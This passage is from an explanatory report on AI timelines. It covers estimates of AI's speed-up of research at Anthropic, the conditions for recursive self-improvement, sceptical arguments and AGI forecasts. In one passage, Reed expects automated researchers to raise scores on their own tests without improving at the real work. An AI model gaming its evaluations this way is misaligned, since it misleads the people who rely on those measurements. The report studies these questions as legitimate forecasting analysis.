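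Tadepalli used a sevenfold labour uplift to explain much of METR's result, then worked out its implications. Greenblatt's model gives labour slightly more weight than experiment compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, while Cotra uses 0.5 for both. Under Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold labour uplift is worth as much as an 11-fold increase in experiment compute. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute (94% if the uplift were tenfold) to losing its best AI models. It should also prefer firing 98% of its researchers, because adding researchers helps less than making them faster. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

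OpenAI asked its own researchers about this kind of trade for *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel to its September report. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Either answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

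GPT-5.2 was already capable at its release in late 2025, so the total benefit of AI must be greater than 1.3 times. But METR compares the present with the period before October 2025, so GPT-5.2 is close to the right baseline. The survey is also limited as evidence about Anthropic because it covers a different company, and because researchers may be no better at imagining work with 40% fewer colleagues than at guessing a multiple.

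Self-reports in general deserve suspicion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Tadepalli gives an example of how an honest person might overstate a speed-up. Reviewing METR's assessment took eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a full working week without it, which is a fivefold speed-up, but only for one burst of work.

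Counting the code people produce is a way to measure the speedup without asking them about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) estimates that if coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would lead to √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The estimate hardly changes with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other, because people shift their time towards whatever is most useful.

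Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5 times, because AI speeds up unimportant code the most. The true figure could be lower, because AI may write longer code for the same task and researchers now build tools they would not have bothered to write by hand. If AI's code is 1.8 times as long as human code for the same task, the estimate falls to about 2. By the same formula, a tenfold uplift would require a hundredfold increase in code, unless AI also helps a great deal with the rest of researchers' work.

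The table converts each estimate of labour uplift into a speed-up in overall progress. It uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that software supplies 65% of normal progress, a share that reproduces Tadepalli's results. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at about 60% to 80%. The calculation keeps experiment compute on trend and does not account for easy ideas running out.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall progress |
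|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff survey, autumn 2026, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| METR survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4–2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Cotra, working back from METR's result, October 2026 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |

In its survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. The same people reported a median threefold gain in speed, so asking only about speed tends to produce a bigger number. Cotra's row is above 2 because she accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which the formula leaves out. Without that adjustment, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.4 times. Kwa's estimate is for the spring, and Anthropic has better models now, but an increase from 2.5 to 5 or more in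 about half a year would still be very fast.

Experiment compute may explain the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute from its usual level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

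If that happened, the labour uplift needed to double overall progress would fall from 5.4 times to about 3.1, which is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. AI would still be the larger cause. For AI and compute to contribute equally, as Tadepalli expects, experiment compute would have to be nearly three times its usual level, with a labour uplift of 2.3. Anthropic would probably have needed many more chips to reach that level, because experiments already take most of the compute that AI companies spend on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. METR may have allowed for experiment compute in its 80% guess, but the published evidence does not settle the matter.

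Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up. Six months ago its best public model was clearly weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and its new Gemini models now compete with theirs. If better internal models made researchers seven or ten times faster, the leaders should have pulled away. This is evidence against the largest uplift figures, but weaker evidence against an uplift of two or three, which a rival with plenty of compute and good ideas could overcome. *My picture of the present in AI* also raises the possibility that Google's staff use other companies' models. Tadepalli accepts that there is probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models.

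An uplift of roughly 2 to 5 times, combined with some extra experiment compute, fits most of this evidence better than an uplift of either 1.3 or 10 times. Anthropic's own AI would still account for part of the company's acceleration, but more human work would remain to be automated than Cotra's figure suggests.

### When progress feeds on itself

A company could double its pace of progress once and stay there. Cotra's more alarming conclusion, that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, needs each speed-up to cause another. Whether this happens depends on a number that economists of AI call the return to research, here r. If each doubling of research effort yields r doublings of software efficiency, progress feeds on itself when

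r > 1

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software twice as efficient would let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. This would double the research effort, which would yield another r doublings of efficiency. Each doubling would take longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1, because the gain from better software would then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

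Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and that doubling the effort would double the speed of research if ideas did not get harder to find. If r is 1.5, the next two doublings take 4.8 and 3.8 months. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress gradually stalls unless people keep adding chips or staff.

This assumes that research needs only AI labour. If experiments matter as much as labour and the compute for them stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research effort by only half a doubling (about 41%). The condition then becomes r > 2, or r > 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponents. It could be even harder to meet if researchers cannot replace experiments with more thinking, because extra AI labour would then become less and less useful.

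Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of their two models implied that labour could replace compute fairly easily. The other, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, implied that it could not.

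The return to research is a little easier to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. They assume that both efficiency and effort triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1, the threshold. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, so the table shows r for the other estimates they collect, still assuming that effort triples each year.

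| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining, the figure they use) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 |

Only the last of these would meet the stricter condition that applies when experiment compute is fixed. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower r for the same gain in efficiency. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

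Even an r above 1 would not be enough today, because AI does not yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two more links to the chain: how much better software improves the models, and how much better models increase research effort. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or compute. In simplified form their condition is

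r × (points gained from better software) × (research effort gained per point) > 1

where the points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the other two terms are proportional rates of change. The data suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research productivity would then have to rise by about 15% for each extra point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

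So far the gain looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If Anthropic's staff were right in the spring that AI made them four times as productive, their productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point. In the paper's view, the fourfold figure is too high.

Spread over the same 16 points, Cotra's tenfold uplift would come to about 15% per point. But Anthropic's October models are further up the index, so the gain per point would be smaller, and labour is only part of research effort. The gains may also have been uneven, with almost nothing from the first few points and a lot from the latest ones, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising. METR's assessment came out seven weeks after the September version of their paper, and nobody outside Anthropic has the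 data to redo the calculation for the autumn's models.

Progress could pass the threshold for a while and then fall back. AI is best at improving things that a computer can check quickly, such as how efficiently a program uses its chips. If that efficiency is at 50%, it can at most double. Other parts of training would then limit progress until AI learned to improve those too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary speedups and think a lasting acceleration is possible in the near future.

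In a July note on the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose". They give no separate value for r. They consider the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part. They do not find the evidence for a bottleneck in data, compute or experiments overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The companies could narrow the range considerably. The paper suggests randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

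## Would automated AI research bring general AI and rapid change in the world?

A self-sustaining research loop would produce AI that is very good at AI research. To transform the world, the AI would also have to become good at nearly all other cognitive work, and that ability would then have to change what happens outside the AI companies. A person can accept either of these steps and doubt the other.

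### From AI research to other work

The AI Futures Project's model assumes that more AI research is enough to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, any sign of faster AI research is also a sign that general AI is near. Many people with long timelines reject the assumption because they think general AI also needs things that a laboratory cannot produce by itself, especially data about other kinds of work. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast gives them no reason to change their minds, because METR did not study whether faster AI research leads to general AI. Tadepalli finds their objection plausible but has not settled on a view.

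Part of the problem is that many tasks are hard to specify or check, which leaves reinforcement learning with little feedback to learn from. Nobody can tell quickly whether a company chose the right merger or a government sent the right reply to an ultimatum, and people may still disagree years later.

The other part is missing data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their work, including code and the corrections to it. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A model can write convincingly about how to negotiate a loan without having been trained on records of what negotiators did at each step and how the negotiations turned out.

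Reed also doubts that AI skills spread from one field to another as easily as people hope. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, says each one takes an engineer a week and targets a single weakness in a leading model. If AI companies have to add skills this way, automating AI research would not suddenly supply the remaining ones. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is some evidence against Reed's view, though developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

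Simulated practice may not solve the problem, because somebody has to check that the simulation resembles the job. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and Reed expects automated researchers to raise scores on their own tests without improving at the real work. Simulations also cannot contain necessary information that does not exist until people act, such as customers' reactions to a product that nobody has yet tried to sell.

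A natural reply is that a superhuman AI researcher could find ways for AI to learn such tasks from less data. We know this kind of learning is possible because people do it. A trainee lawyer reads a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, yet becomes competent after a few years of practice. AI that learned as efficiently might pick up an unfamiliar job from only a few examples, or while doing it (continual learning).

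Reed answers that much of the past improvement in AI efficiency seems to have come from better data, not from algorithms that learn more from the same data. He adds that even a vast gain in efficiency achieves nothing where there is no relevant data, and that researchers confined to a data centre could not tell a good continual-learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. The first point is the weakest, because it concerns what human researchers have managed, not what better researchers could do. The other two are persuasive about an AI that nobody outside the company uses. But customers already use AI companies' models for real work, and if they agreed to share the experience an efficient learner gained there, it could learn in thousands of offices at once and pass on what it learned to all its copies.

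The missing data therefore seems more likely to delay progress than to block it permanently. The length of the delay depends on how soon each kind of work shows its results. A salesperson learns within the hour whether a call succeeded, while a school reform may take a decade to judge. Even Reed thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

### Lambert and Naam on the limits of self-improvement

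The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts very fast gains in the parts of AI development where a computer can check the results. Developers can measure how much text each chip processes per second during training, or what an answer costs to produce, and AI agents can work continuously to improve those numbers. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman at this engineering within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model. This would make experiments much easier, but he does not expect it to produce fundamentally different models, or superhuman abilities of much economic value outside mathematics and coding.

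His reasons are in an essay from March, *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). AI agents do well at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. People also decide who gets the computing power, and Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of it to an AI to use unsupervised. Adding more agents brings smaller and smaller gains, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and because some of the work cannot be divided. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up from sharing out a job:

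speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the job that can be divided and n is the number of workers. Suppose that 90% of a research project can be divided. Four agents would finish it about three times as fast as one agent, but 10,000 agents would finish it only ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% would take as long as ever.

Lambert expects most of that remainder to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time that experiments take. A Superhuman AI Researcher would by definition have such intuition. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that this milestone is close, and has less bearing on what would follow it. He thinks the progress he describes could still produce AGI in the everyday sense of AI that replaces most remote workers.

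Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, its current strength would be about 0.1 to 0.2. The productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring gives a higher figure, about 0.6 of what Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires, although the staff probably overestimated the gain. Both figures are below the threshold, but at 0.6 a modest improvement could be enough to cross it.

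Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main arguments: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, but that argument was weakened less than six weeks later, when METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic. The argument about cost has better support. Smith cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

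*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to another possible limit, the time each trip around the loop takes. Capability can grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot grow without limit in a finite time unless that time per trip shrinks rapidly towards zero. For instance, if training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve generations a year, however large the gains from each.

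Smith also gives the opposing argument of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is much like mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects a similar leap in AI research because it also has checkable answers and rewards persistence and wide reading. This is a good reply to Naam, but it does not answer Reed's objection. If AI masters AI research quickly because the results are easy to check, that is little evidence that it will do the same in work whose results are hard to check.

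Naam does expect AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that the world would change slowly even if AI could do nearly all cognitive work. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They present this slow change under human control as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities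 to it.

Their argument separates AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption by people and organisations, each of which advances at its own pace. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits adoption in two and lists what slows each stage.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches |
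| Applications | An AI code editor | The last practical details, and AI that is capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Factories reorganised for electric power | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

The stages also affect one another. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to learn from cars on real roads. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If he and Reed are both right, slow adoption would delay general AI itself as well as its effects.

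This is why Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone with sudden effects. A better model improves the methods, but hospitals and courts still have to change how they work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) separates four things that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none guarantees any other. A superintelligence might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

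Narayanan also argues that AI is already capable enough to transform the economy. People still have to make it reliable, connect it to existing systems, supply the unwritten knowledge of professions such as medicine, and revise regulations that forbid its use. He expects this to take a couple of decades, even if the models never improve again. This is a good argument against the idea that one product launch could remake the economy, but it is weaker against the idea that AGI could bring rapid change, because several of these tasks are cognitive. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could do much of the connecting itself, and could learn an office's unwritten rules as a new employee does.

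*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

### Narayanan's exception, and his chain

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. They thought so little of the possibility that they had barely discussed it in their original essay, which surprised Scott Alexander, who saw it as a central point of disagreement. In his keynote, Narayanan leaves more room for it. He now says the framework is right unless a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

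Narayanan takes the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously, but the term covers a wide range of meanings. At one end, an AI proposes changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he considers a glorified version of something software has done for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He thinks humanlike creativity is still a long way off, and he does not believe that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

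In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI does at different levels of automation. Some people read it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that none of these stages guarantees the next: delegating tasks, automating them, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

He gives evidence for several of the gaps. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet the companies still need engineers, and their software has not clearly improved for users. He expects that people will hand over whatever they understand well enough to specify and spend their time on the essential but ill-defined work in between. Faster work may not bring faster progress either. By most measures, science has been slowing down while individual scientists have become more productive, and AI could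 make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models.

METR's assessment, published a few weeks later, weakens this last point. Faster work at Anthropic seems to have brought faster progress, at least on benchmarks. Narayanan could answer that benchmarks do not measure true progress, which he thinks becomes clear only in retrospect, but that would make his claim very hard to test while it still matters.

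The whole chain can also be fairly likely even if every link is uncertain. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. At 50% per link, it would be 3%. Narayanan shows that people should multiply the probabilities instead of assuming that one step brings all the others, but he does not supply the probabilities.

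Narayanan does treat fully autonomous self-improvement as a special case for safety. As long as people do some of the work between tasks, they have chances to notice and correct mistakes. Full autonomy could remove those chances, and he considers it a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses.

### The same date, followed by different worlds

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, offers a way to compare these views. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years or so, those fields would make in each calendar year.

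Cotra describes three kinds of answer. The rates in this table are invented to show how far apart the answers are. Each rate stays constant for simplicity, although people who expect a takeoff usually expect the pace to keep rising.

| View | What happens after full automation | Years of progress per calendar year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | Research goes modestly faster, or merely avoids slowing down | 1.5 | 3 years |
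| Slow takeoff | AI speeds up its own progress once it also automates physical production, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years | 10 | 20 years |
| Fast takeoff | AI improves its own software for months, then quickly develops technology that would have taken people centuries | 200 | 400 years |

Three people who all expect AGI in 2028 could each hold a different one of these views and disagree about nearly everything that would happen afterward. At the lowest rate in the table, a country six months ahead in AI would have a lead equal to nine months of weapons research at the old pace, which a rival could probably tolerate. At the highest rate, the lead would equal a century of research. Cotra argues that differing estimates of this rate also underlie disagreements about whether AI could drive humanity extinct and whether to slow its development.

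Physical limits also matter by this yardstick. If thinking takes half the time of a typical engineering project, and building and testing take the other half, instant thinking would only double the pace. To go much faster, AI would have to choose experiments so well that far fewer were necessary, or build and run many more of them at once. People who expect a slow takeoff think this is possible but would require robots and factories, which take time to build. A fast takeoff would require AI to find ways around most of that work, and nobody has shown that it could. Doubling the pace of physical technology would still be a very large change by historical standards.

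Different definitions of AGI can make these disagreements look bigger than they are. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind. They may then predict a long gap between AGI and superintelligence only because they count from an earlier milestone. Williams, who shares many of the sceptics' doubts, thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction.

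### How far AI has spread so far

A quarter of US businesses were using AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share was above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, with no increase since the previous survey.

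These figures suggest that AI has spread widely but has not yet changed most people's work much. The leading AI companies' sales are about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world's economic output. Sales do not measure how much customers gain, but customers would probably spend more on AI if it had already transformed their businesses.

Evidence on jobs also suggests that capable AI does not quickly replace workers. Narayanan and his colleagues looked at companies that blamed lay-offs on AI and found that all of them were under financial pressure. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Narayanan explains that when a task becomes cheaper,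 people often want more of it. He also says that AI speeds up coding and debugging, which he estimates were only about a third of software work, but does not speed up deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result.

All this is evidence against the prediction that the AI of 2024 or 2025 would have transformed the economy by now, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI did part of the work and people did the rest. If AI could do all of it more cheaply, more demand for scans would not necessarily mean more demand for radiologists. The surveys also cover a period when most companies were still learning to use tools that needed close supervision. They cover ordinary workplaces, whereas AI companies can automate their own research long before most other firms have changed how they work.

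Adoption can also speed up abruptly when a product removes an obstacle. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure to show that people don't necessarily use a technology they have access to. But use rose sharply in August 2025, when GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. The increase shows that companies can easily remove some barriers once they notice them.

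AGI would remove only some barriers. It could rewrite a company's software and train the staff, but it could not make a ten-year drug trial finish in one year or vote to change the law. It also would not always have to wait for existing companies to adapt. Reed suggests that AI companies may do best by moving into whole industries themselves, one at a time. An insurer run by AI from the start would have no old procedures to replace, though it would still need a licence.

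## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how accurate have they been?

Published forecasts for AGI range from the end of 2026 to the second half of this century. They differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently, and partly because some answered before the biggest surprises of 2026. But in the spring of 2026, two groups forecasting similar milestones still disagreed by about 20 years.

### The current forecasts

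The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry about AI every month, along with superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

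The 2050 figure is easy to misquote because it assumes AGI will arrive this century, leaving out the 20% chance that it won't. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians of different answers.

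The question also asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives. The institute had earlier corrected a report, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), because of a problem with similar wording. Readers pointed out that the institute had asked what share of panellists would later pick a certain scenario, then reported the answer as the scenario's probability.

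AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047, and respondents gave a 10% chance that it would happen by 2027. A newer survey, taken in December 2024 and published in 2026, asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer was about 2054.

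Company leaders expect AGI much sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official March 2025 forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects forecasts from two other company leaders and from Metaculus, a site where thousands of people submit forecasts. The post's figures are approximate, and it gives 2040 for a researcher survey whose published median is 2047.

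In November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'*. A month earlier, investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not define AGI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
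| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
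| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not given | AGI | About 50% by 2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Not given | AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem | Median about 2054 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

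The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. A pause would make them irrelevant without making them wrong.

### Definitions, timing and real disagreement

Differences in definition can account for gaps as large as the 69 years between the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and about occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that rewording a question can substantially change the answers. AI Impacts therefore asks some people for the year when a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. The review also says that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

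Forecasts also depend on when they were made. The researchers' median date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The LEAP panel answered months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The panel might give earlier dates today, but its members had not been changing their minds quickly. In nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

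Forecasters still disagree widely. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's lead forecaster, had a median of roughly mid-2029 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Within weeks of that forecast, LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI. LEAP's definition requires, if anything, less ability, since its AGI need not beat the top experts. Its conditions on price, availability and agreement among panellists might add a few years, but hardly 20. The two groups probably disagree about whether automated AI research would speed itself up and spread to other work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) noted that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

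Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single median date.

### From *AI 2027* to the November forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI companies automating coding and then reaching superintelligence within a single year. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably go more slowly.

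In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group said a major reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, METR's findings at Anthropic contradicted that assumption.

The forecasts shortened through 2026, as the medians for the Automated Coder show.

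| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to new METR data, faster estimated doubling times and a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6. The model impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. Nobody has measured what time horizon the milestone requires, so this part of the change rests on his impression of the model.

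By August the group wanted a better method. Lifland and colleagues pointed out that perhaps no finite time horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed from AI keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

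where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With an uplift of 4 today, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the date would be September 2027. With an uplift of 1.2, near the top of METR's own measured range, it would be May 2029. The result depends even more on the doubling time. At ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would move to early 2030.

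The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes AI speeding up its own development as it automates more of the work. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same answer, but this agreement is less reassuring because the same few people chose the settings for all three. The group says it tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen some of the results, and the group accepts that it may have been unconsciously biased.

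The forecasters differed more in their uncertainty than in their medians. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Lifland and colleagues give the 90% dates as January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland had moved his forecast later to allow for data shortages and unknown flaws in the model. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

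### How the group reached 2027

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported a twofold acceleration and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

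The group used several quick methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, along with its full model.

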